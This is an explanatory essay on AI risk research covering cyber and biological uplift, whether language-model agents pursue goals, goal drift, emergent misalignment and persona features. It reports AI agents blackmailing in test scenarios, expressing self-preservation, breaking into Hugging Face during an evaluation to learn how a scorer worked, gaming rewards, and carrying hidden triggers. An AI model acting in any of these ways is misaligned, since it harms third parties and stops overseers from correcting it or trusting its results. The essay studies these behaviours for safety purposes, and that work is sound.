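OpenAI also classifies its own models partly by whether they can find unknown flaws. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* reserves the "Critical" level in cybersecurity for models that can find and exploit such flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level. Companies have commercial reasons to describe their models as powerful, but this classification also led OpenAI to restrict access to a product it wanted to sell.

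The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran GPT-6 Astra in simulated networks with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reported these figures in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A simulation can be easier than a real, defended network, so the figures don't measure the chance of success in the real world. They do show that a model can carry out a long series of steps in a setting it has to explore for itself.

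### Whether danger needs novelty

Models can also produce things in biology that no text contains. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two Claude models designed new proteins for 15 targets with little human involvement. More than 20% of the designs worked in laboratory tests, though the success rate ranged from zero to 90% depending on the target.

But a person who wants to cause harm may not need anything new. Noah Smith argued in 2023 that a chatbot could tell terrorists only what they could have found with a determined search. The mistaken announcement about GPT-5 is a good reason to doubt this, because GPT-5 found published solutions that Bloom, an expert who had spent years cataloguing Erdős's problems, had missed. A novice, who may not know which words to search for or which of two conflicting papers to believe, could gain even more from pure retrieval. A model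 can also explain a passage in simpler terms and answer questions when something goes wrong.

Götting and colleagues (2025) measured some of this knowledge with the *Virology Capabilities Test*, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories. They chose questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Expert virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the test. So a model from early 2025 could already answer some questions whose answers experts could not readily look up.

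The counterargument is that knowledge is not the main obstacle. Laboratory work takes manual skill, much of it learned through practice. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told Scripps News that good students do fiddly experimental tasks almost instinctively, and that robots are not close to matching them.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with language models or with only the internet. The tasks stand in for steps in more dangerous work. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, so the models gave no measurable uplift on the main outcome.

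So few people finished that this outcome could hardly have shown a benefit. If the groups were about equal in size, four people with models finished and five without. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers later pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate reduction in success, no effect and more than a doubling.

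The trial is evidence against a very large uplift from mid-2025 models, and it supports the idea that a lack of hands-on skill holds novices back. It doesn't specifically support the retrieval view, because a model that understood everything about virology might also fail to give a novice that skill. Models have improved a great deal since then, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

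Developers' thresholds for biological risk cover both known and new threats. OpenAI's 2025 framework rates a model "High" if it could help people with basic training create known threats, and "Critical" if it could help experts create new ones. In July 2025 the company treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could give novices that much help.

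Anthropic made a similar distinction in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but wrote that the model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Such groups can hire people with the laboratory skills that the novices in the trial lacked. Missing knowledge may therefore be a larger part of what holds these groups back, and a trial with novices can't measure how much a model would help them.

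## Whether agents built from next-token predictors pursue goals

The cases so far involve a person who gets a model's help with a harmful aim, but many warnings about AI concern an agent that pursues a goal nobody gave it. David Manheim's *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* distinguishes several deflationary answers, including that a text predictor has no goals of its own. On this view, training optimises the model to predict text, and the model no longer optimises anything once training stops. Any aim its output seems to have must belong to the user who wrote the prompt or to a character in the text.

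Next-token prediction is only part of how developers train current models, as The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) points out. Developers also use reinforcement learning to reward particular results, such as code that passes its tests.

The argument would have a gap even if models were trained only to predict text. A training objective explains how a model got its weights, but it doesn't determine what the trained model will tend to bring about. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, yet people also devote their lives to chess or God. A model trained to predict text could likewise have a different goal or no goal at all.

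### Inside the loop

Suppose someone asks an agent to book the cheapest train from Leeds to London on Friday. The agent works like this:

1. The software around the model assembles one long text. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of tools and the user's request.
2. The model continues this text one token at a time. It may write some reasoning, followed by a tool call, which is a line in a fixed format that requests Friday's trains.
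3. The software recognises the format and runs the search.
4. The software adds the search results to the end of the text.
5. The model continues the longer text, perhaps with a call that buys a £31 ticket. The loop repeats until the model writes that the task is finished or the software reaches a limit.

If c is the text so far, a is the model's output and o is the result from the tool, then each turn of the loop does this:

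cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + aₜ + oₜ, with aₜ drawn from P(a | cₜ)

The plus signs mean joining the texts end to end. The weights behind P usually stay fixed, so anything the agent learns during the task has to be in the text or in files it can reopen.

An agent's goal of finding a cheap ticket could be in several places. It is in the request, and the agent may have copied it into a plan or a file of notes. It could also be in the software that runs the model, for example as a rule that restarts the model until a booking reference appears. The weights could make the model tend to finish whatever task it gets, or favour some outcome regardless of the task. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by changing the request, notes, software or weights one at a time. If an agent with no saved notes works towards the same outcome under many unrelated requests, the goal is probably in the weights.

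Millière and Buckner argue that agents built from language models are not fully autonomous, because their behaviour always goes back to a prompt that a human wrote. But the prompt can leave the agent's specific goals open. They describe Voyager, an agent that used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft without human help. One of its components proposed increasingly hard tasks, and the agent wrote and improved code to carry them out. People had told it to explore but had not chosen the individual tasks.

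The loop also helps explain Margaret Mitchell's view that AI systems, unlike language models, are not stochastic parrots. In a 2026 post that a reader quotes under *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, she describes how a model parrots small spans of text that are probable continuations of what came before, which is step 2 of the loop. A system can have properties that its parts lack. A thermometer has no target temperature, and neither does a boiler, but a thermostat that connects them will keep a room at 20 °C. Someone can therefore accept the parrot description of a model and still expect an agent built from it to pursue goals.

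Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, extends the parrot metaphor to whole agent systems. He describes agents as parrots stacked into a "stochastic flock" and compares them to high-speed stock-trading algorithms. He accepts that these systems can keep rewriting code until it works, but he worries that their errors accumulate unnoticed and that nobody is accountable for them.

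Salvaggio later had doubts about the metaphor, partly because of Mitchell's post. In *On Flocks* (Cybernetic Forests), he adds that expert criticism of language models never depended on their being useless. The flock metaphor is therefore mainly a claim about what language models are, and it doesn't predict that an agent will fail to pursue a goal.

### What counts as a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a permissive standard, the intentional stance, under which we can say that a system has goals to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*.

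They start with a candidate goal and build a family of predictions. Each prediction assumes that the system achieves the goal to a certain degree and otherwise acts as randomly as possible. They then take the prediction that fits the system's behaviour best and compare it with pure guessing. For a single decision, the score is

average of [ln P(action under the best prediction) − ln (1 / number of options)]

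In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The first term then averages 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, and a 50/50 guess gives ln ½ ≈ −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

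A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure detects whether the result is an accident, not whether the mouse likes cheese. The measure doesn't depend on the system's internals, so a lookup table of the mouse's moves would get the same score as the mouse. An agent that reliably buys the cheapest ticket would score highly, but the score wouldn't show whether the goal came from the user or from the weights.

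A low score may only mean that a system is bad at a task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measured how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, each model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had a small random error, so measuring a block several times helped. The researchers also asked each model to estimate the height of a single block. They used its errors on that simpler task to simulate how tall a tower it could build if it tried as hard on the full task.

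Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model measures blocks well enough to build towers averaging 17 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from three companies in the spring of 2025, and most fell short of 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once before going ahead. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap.

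This is decent evidence that the models of early 2025 were not relentless optimisers. But the models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, so goal-directedness seems to be a fairly stable property of a model, not just an effect of the prompt. The test also covered only goals the researchers assigned. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to finish quickly, which would make them look careless about the tower.

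Stricter accounts of goals require more than predictable behaviour. The standard theory of agency, as MacDermott and colleagues call it, requires that mental states such as goals explain an agent's actions. Searle holds that nothing without consciousness could have real motives.

Another criterion, used by psychologists, is whether an action depends on the value of its outcome. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food should stop when it no longer wants the food. If it carries on, pressing the lever is just a habit.

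Agents only partly meet this criterion of learning from consequences. The result of an action enters the text and can change what the agent does next, but it does not change the weights. Reinforcement learning does change the weights according to consequences, but this happens during training, so it meets the criterion only if we treat training as part of the agent's own history. Dennett's permissive standard is enough for predicting damage, as Häggström's argument about z-desires implies.

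### A character who wants to survive

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds give the most careful version of the claim that goals belong to characters. They argue that a chatbot plays a part, like an improv actor. The prompt describes a character, and the model continues the text as that character plausibly would. In their view, the underlying model has no beliefs or goals, not even simulated ones.

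Shanahan and colleagues add that the model doesn't commit to a single character. A person playing twenty questions picks an object and sticks with it, but a chatbot just gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits. They think a chatbot's character works the same way, with many possible characters at the start and fewer as the conversation goes on.

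In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Imitation explains some alarming conversations like this one. The training text is full of people who want to live and fictional computers that attack humans to save themselves, and a model can easily imitate either.

Shanahan and colleagues warn that an agent playing a character with a survival instinct could still do "at least as much harm as a real human facing a severe threat". If the agent can send email or use a bank account, its victim could lose real money. They also point out that such a character could try to preserve different things, such as the servers it runs on, every running copy of the chatbot or only the current conversation. The agent's actions would depend partly on which character it played.

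Their paper is mainly about models trained only to predict text. They write that it is unclear how well the account applies after reinforcement learning, when the distinction between the model and its characters may start to break down. They also cite an experiment by Perez and colleagues in which some training on human feedback made models express a desire for self-preservation more often.

The role-play account does make a prediction. If an agent's goal belongs to a character, changing the text should change the goal.

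### Agents that lose their goal

Experiments on goal drift test this prediction. Arike and colleagues designed the original test, described in *Technical Report* (2025). An agent manages a portfolio in a simulated stock market, and its system prompt gives it one of two conflicting goals, maximising profit or minimising emissions. Messages such as news and stakeholder requests then push it towards the other goal. Every agent they tested drifted to some extent, though a more forceful system prompt reduced the drift considerably.

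Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They calculated drift at each step from the money invested:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

An agent scores 0 if all its money is in the right stocks, 0.2 if 80% is in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones, and 1 if all of it is in the wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model tested, drifted, while the other models stayed at 0 for all 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations.

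They then gave the newer models a record of 30 steps in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its assigned goal, and let them take over for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted the same pressure before, but this time they continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Some of the others identified the right goal but struggled to follow it.

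In another experiment, the researchers replaced the system prompt halfway through, telling an agent that had been maximising profit to reduce emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The version of Claude that writes out its reasoning usually adopted it, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

These failures partly support the deflationary view. An agent that adopts a goal from another model's record seems to be continuing a pattern, and Arike and colleagues had already identified pattern-matching as the main cause of drift. But the view less easily explains why most of the newer models ignored 30 steps of pressure. By Dennett's standard, those models had a goal, although it came from the system prompt.

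It isn't clear whether drift or resistance to it is more reassuring. An agent that drifts easily from its goal would have trouble carrying out a long deception. Menon and colleagues point out that agents that resist drift don't have this limitation and may be harder to correct. But an agent that drifts can also pick up an objective its own instructions forbid from another agent's work, which matters when companies run many agents that read each other's output.

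### Blackmail in an invented company

In the trading test, the rival goal comes from other people's messages. Anthropic's 2025 experiments on what it calls agentic misalignment studied agents that met obstacles to their goals. In the blackmail experiments, the model could try to prevent an impending event by blackmailing someone. Other scenarios gave models a chance to spy for a competitor or, in extreme cases, to take actions that could lead to a death. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of how describing software in human terms affects readers, includes part of Anthropic's post about the experiments.

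Models from every major provider that Anthropic tested did some of these things at least some of the time. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion or error. It also wrote that it knew of no cases of models behaving like this in real use.

A month later, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute criticised this kind of work in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of harmful goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. They urge researchers who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

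Anthropic's explanation is vulnerable to this criticism. A model's written reasoning is more text from the same model, so a strategic-sounding plan can't by itself show that a strategy caused the model's action. The scenarios also resemble thriller plots, and a model that simply continued the plot might write the blackmail email.

Control experiments could help decide between these explanations. If the model is trying to prevent something, it should stop using blackmail when the threat is removed but the compromising information stays in the story. If it is following a plot, changes to the story's style should affect its behaviour more. Neither result would show that the behaviour is harmless, because a real office can also contain a secret and a threat. Companies mostly need to know how often real work resembles the scenario closely enough to trigger the same behaviour.

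### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, some of the agents OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had scripted the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI published its account in August as *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

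METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published its own findings that month in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

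By Dennett's standard, these agents were pursuing a goal, because we can predict much more about the attack by assuming that they wanted to understand the scorer than by assuming that they were producing likely text. The attack doesn't fit the strong form of the no-goals inference, that nothing built from a language model will pursue a goal. The weak form, that agents pursue only the goals their instructions give them, can be partly defended, because an evaluation implicitly asks for a good score and knowing how the scorer works helps to get one. The agents may have pursued an assigned goal by means that nobody wanted, which is the danger Russell described.

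A single incident is still an anecdote, however well documented. Repeated trials better address Summerfield and colleagues' objection to anecdotal evidence. In more than a quarter of runs on the UK institute's simulated networks, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did.

### Goals, imitation and rewards

Behaviour like this has at least three possible explanations. The agent may be pursuing an outcome. It may be imitating what people, fictional computers or other agents do in similar texts. Or it may be repeating behaviour that earned rewards in training, whether or not that behaviour gets it anything now. These explanations lead to different predictions about how the agent will act if researchers change the conditions.

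| What researchers change | If the agent pursues an outcome | If it imitates texts | If it repeats rewarded behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| They block the usual route to the result. | It finds another route. | It does what characters in similar texts do, which may be to give up. | It finds another route if training rewarded persistence. |
| They rewrite the situation so that it no longer resembles a familiar story. | It behaves much as before. | The behaviour becomes rarer. | It behaves much as before if the task still resembles its training tasks. |
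| They make the result worthless to the task. | It stops. | It continues if the story would. | It continues, at least for a while. |

Reward training explains the interest in the scorer well. Developers often use automatic scorers to decide which behaviour to reward, so a model that learns how a scorer works can earn more reward than one that only does the task. Such training may also make a model misbehave in unrelated ways. Imitation explains the choice of target less naturally, because the training text probably contains few stories about breaking into a company to learn how a test is marked.

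Imitation could still explain how the attack spread. The agents could read each other's messages, and Menon and colleagues found that some models, when given another agent's record, continue in the same direction. Roughly 500 agents did not join the attack, which would be surprising if every agent had the same fixed goal in its weights. Perhaps a few agents began to investigate the scorer because of their training, and others copied them. The published counts aren't enough to confirm this, but investigators could check whether the agents that joined had read more of the board than those that didn't.

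The explanations can also be true together. Rewards can produce a system that finds new ways to reach an outcome, and such a system has a goal by Dennett's standard, however it was produced. Manheim argues that critics can always reply that these goals aren't genuine, but the reply then no longer predicts anything about what agents will do.

The evidence so far is much weaker for goals that last beyond a single task. The agents in July were working on an evaluation, and their aim related to it. To show that a model has a lasting goal of its own, researchers would have to find it pursuing that goal in unrelated tasks, with new instructions, no saved notes and no messages from other agents.

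## What emergent misalignment shows about a model's values

A model can lack a lasting goal and still show similar attitudes in many unrelated conversations. People who aren't worried about such attitudes often argue that a model's apparent values are the values in its training text (the data-mirroring account). If they are right, any harmful attitude has a source in the data that developers can find and remove.

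Some famous chatbot failures fit this account well. *The many masks LLMs wear* recounts that in February 2024 a Reddit user complained to Microsoft's Copilot about its new name, "SupremacyAGI", and about being legally required to worship it. Copilot had no such name, but it played along, demanded obedience and threatened users with torture. The complaint read like a scene from a story about a tyrannical computer, and the model continued the story.

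### What each view predicts

Fine-tuning is a good way to test the account, because researchers know exactly what the new examples contain. They can train a model on examples of one bad habit and then ask it about unrelated subjects.

A lookup table would change only its entries for prompts like those in the examples, so its other answers should stay the same.

If the model imitates characters, a harmful habit should spread to other behaviors that its earlier training text associates with that habit. In books and online, people who secretly harm others in one way often harm them in other ways too, so training on examples of one kind of harm could make the model write as that sort of person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts with odds of 1:1,000 that the assistant in the text is malicious rather than helpful, and that a malicious assistant is twice as likely to write each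 example. Ten examples multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which makes them roughly even. But if the user asked for a bad example to show a class, a helpful assistant would be just as likely to write it, so the odds would stay at 1:1,000 however many examples there were.

A habit learned in training could also spread in a way that no association explains. If training on insecure code made a model favor owls, neither the lookup-table view nor the stochastic-parrot view would have predicted it.

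### Insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an experiment they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which a user asks for help and the assistant replies with code that contains a security flaw, with no comment or warning. In one task, the user asks for a function that copies a file. The assistant's code copies it, but also lets anyone with access to the computer change the copy.

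The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks, as expected. The researchers then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another GPT-4o model scored the answers for harm, and a similar model removed incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. It wrote that AI should enslave humans and advised a user who was fed up with her husband to hire a hitman. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers selected the questions, so these figures don't measure how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

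Three control experiments narrow down the cause:

- Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not show the same broad misalignment either. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests, so they had not simply lost their safety training.
- In the last control, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. These models did not become broadly misaligned.

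The last control is the most informative because it changed only the reason for the code. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content of its replies. The odds calculation gives the same result.

The researchers also found the effect in a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so it doesn't depend on a company's safety training. After fine-tuning, the base model answered everything with code, so they had to place their questions inside a programming task. This makes the evidence less clear, because insecure code and hostile answers are harder to tell apart in that setting.

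This experiment refutes the strong form of the inference about values, that training on examples can only make a model repeat the attitudes in them, because the training code expresses no opinion about husbands or human freedom. The result is also hard to explain if the model is a lookup table, since the new examples contain no entries on either subject.

But the simple story about characters predicts more misalignment than the model showed. After 6,000 examples, the odds calculation would make a malicious assistant almost certain, yet most of the model's answers were not misaligned.

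### Finding the character inside the model

If fine-tuning strengthens a harmful character, researchers should be able to find a trace of it inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a trace. They first showed that GPT-4o also became broadly misaligned after training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, so the effect isn't specific to code. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

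They then used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool behind the Golden Gate Bridge result. This is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after the harmful fine-tuning. They tested each of these by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activity at one layer:

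h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's activity, v is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the push. The strongest feature was the "toxic persona" feature. A positive α made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and a negative α suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

Another model, told to be wrong, wrote the bad advice in these datasets, so the fine-tuned model might have absorbed a whole bad character from that model's writing. To test this, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, giving it only a score for each answer, with higher scores for wrong answers. It also became broadly misaligned. A score carries far too little information to describe a whole bad character, so the training probably strengthened something o3-mini had already learned.

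In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) investigated where such features come from. Harmful fine-tuning made the four open models they studied give misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Steering a single feature raised the rate to 62% in one model that had been trained on good advice. Steering could also lower a misaligned model's rate to about 1%. Steering randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so the result doesn't come from just any disturbance to the model. Only a fifth of the promising features could cause misalignment.

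The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that strongly activated the harmful features. They found many stories about villains and domination, as the mirroring account predicts.

Their next result fits less well. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar difference without any training. With eight pieces of harmful financial advice in its prompt, a model gave misaligned answers 32.4% of the time when the advice appeared as the assistant's earlier answers and 0.7% of the time when it appeared as documents. For advice about extreme sports, the rates were 33.8% and 1.0%.

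These models responded mainly to evidence about what the assistant is like, whereas a model that simply absorbed the attitudes in its text would respond to both versions in much the same way. Searching only for harmful content would therefore miss much of what determines the effect.

### Is there a single evil character?

Soligo and colleagues proposed in 2025 that models misaligned by different datasets share nearly the same internal direction. The cosine similarities between the directions they extracted were mostly above 0.8. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that they could also use a direction from one model to suppress misalignment in another. If this held generally, developers could catch every case by monitoring one direction.

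Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that different kinds of harmful training data don't always produce the same misalignment direction. Bad medical and financial advice produced similar directions, but in one model the directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of about zero. A model misaligned by bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, while removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. A safeguard built for one kind of misalignment could therefore make another kind worse.

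Li and colleagues also found that misalignment fades with distance from the training examples. They ran each original model on the fine-tuning data and averaged its internal activity, giving a centre μ. For a new prompt with activity x, the distance is

d = 1 − cos(x, μ)

After the harmful fine-tuning, prompts further from the centre drew less harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't just switch a model to an evil character that answers every prompt.

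Format also affects how often models give misaligned answers. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, the misalignment rate fell by about half on average. Betley and colleagues found that their insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when they had to reply in code format.

These findings partly support the approximate-retrieval view. If a model answers by resemblance to stored examples, its bad behavior should be strongest on prompts similar to those examples. But resemblance to insecure code can't by itself explain the idea of hiring a hitman, which must have come from elsewhere in the model. The best description so far is that the examples strengthen harmful characters the model had already learned, and that the examples' influence weakens as prompts become less similar to them.

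The pattern of distances is also useful to developers because they can measure it before training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

### Cheating, birds and hidden traits

Some results outside this core set support the idea that the model mirrors a character even more clearly. Several of the same researchers trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds, such as "Brown Titlark" for the American pipit. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model began to answer other questions like a person of that century, saying, for example, that a woman's place is in the home. The bird names don't express that opinion, but the training text includes the writing of many 19th-century authors who held it.

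Reward hacking, which means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, is harder to explain this way. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking during reinforcement learning can also lead to emergent misalignment. Here the harmful behaviour comes from the model's own successful attempts to cheat, so there may be no bad text for developers to delete, and they have to fix the tasks and the scoring instead.

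Misalignment does not always spread broadly. In the OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, although they deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst flawed tasks they could find. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that this "Hacker Opus" cheated freely on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to do things it otherwise refused by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

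The mirroring account fits both outcomes equally well, so a developer can't use it to predict which one will occur. Fiction contains cheats who are wicked in every way and cheats who are otherwise decent, and a model could have learned to imitate both.

Models can also pass on traits to other models through data that seems unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that a model trained on another model's output can inherit a preference for owls or for murder, even though the training data contained no references to violence.

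In a related experiment, Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue nearly 15,000 sequences of numbers. They then deleted the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the numbers. GPT-4o became misaligned, most strongly when questions had the same format as the number tasks. A careful reader might have noticed that 666 and 911 appeared often in that data, but in the experiments Hughes describes, reading the data would not reveal the trait. Developers would have to know which model produced the data and how that model behaved.

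This counts against the claim that developers can find the source of any harm by looking for harmful content. It counts less against the broader claim that attitudes come from data, because the new model still acquired the trait from its training examples.

The most direct test of that broader claim would be to change the text a model is trained on before fine-tuning. If models learn how an AI assistant behaves from stories and forecasts about hostile AI, removing such text, or adding examples of well-behaved AI, should improve their later behaviour. Vetter and colleagues list several such attempts, including one in 2026 by Tice and colleagues that filtered pretraining data to improve alignment.

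An improvement would support the mirroring account, but it would not show that all of a model's attitudes come from its training text, which is the weak form of the inference. Nobody seems to have run the stricter test of removing every text that expresses hostility towards people and retraining. That may be impractical, since novels, histories and news reports are full of such hostility.

### What other groups could reproduce

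Many groups have reproduced emergent misalignment, but its size varies enormously. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, with 3,202 test items in total, and left out items from the same subject area as the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their score is

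Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A model that deceived people in 50% of cases before fine-tuning and 70% afterwards would score 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on good answers to the same prompts, the scores stayed near zero.

The seemingly encouraging result for Qwen3.8-27B may have a technical cause. The researchers trained small sets of added weights instead of retraining the models' own weights, and in this model those additions left an important part of most layers untouched.

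Training on the original dataset of insecure code produced a surprisingly low misalignment rate, averaging 0.00 across the eight models on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had used. Yet the same models became noticeably more discriminatory, with a score of 0.18. Anyone who had used only the original questions would have concluded that the training was harmless. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so individual scores may partly reflect chance.

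Claims about how easily developers can reverse emergent misalignment also need care. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. OpenAI later reported in *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* that harmful fine-tuning also weakens some features, and that strengthening some of them can realign a model. Both results suggest that the model's helpful character remains after fine-tuning and can be recovered.

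But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, show how such a result can mislead. They misaligned a model with risky financial advice and then trained it on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further training on risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the lengths were similar, the model could become misaligned again. They also failed to reproduce an abrupt internal change that earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment. The result with 200 examples used different data, so these experiments don't refute it, but anyone who relies on it should check the lengths of the answers.

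### Why a mirrored character is hard to foresee

The evidence is reasonably consistent with mirroring as an explanation of where harmful attitudes come from. Most of the attitudes in these experiments are familiar from human writing, and the features behind some of them activate on stories about villains. The evidence gives much less support to the reassuring conclusion that developers can therefore trace harm to the data and remove it.

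A company that fine-tunes a model on code from its own archive might screen the archive for hateful or violent text, but insecure code would pass the screen. To predict the code's effect, the company would have to know what the model would infer about the assistant from it, which depends on details such as whether the user asked for the flaw. Even if the company correctly guessed that the code suggests a bad character, it wouldn't know which bad behaviour to expect. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, two fine-tuned models with the same rate on the original questions often differed greatly in how much they deceived or discriminated.

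The company also can't easily remove the character by filtering the training data. A model trained without text about cruelty or fraud would be poor at recognising either, so developers have reason to keep most of that text. As long as they do, the model can learn to write as a cruel or fraudulent person, and later training may make it do so more often.

Testing the finished model helps, but misaligned behaviour may appear only in some conditions. Betley and colleagues trained models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a certain word. Hacker Opus behaved well until it had a visible grader. A company that tests its coding assistant only with ordinary chat questions could also miss the problem, because misalignment is often stronger when the task resembles the training examples.

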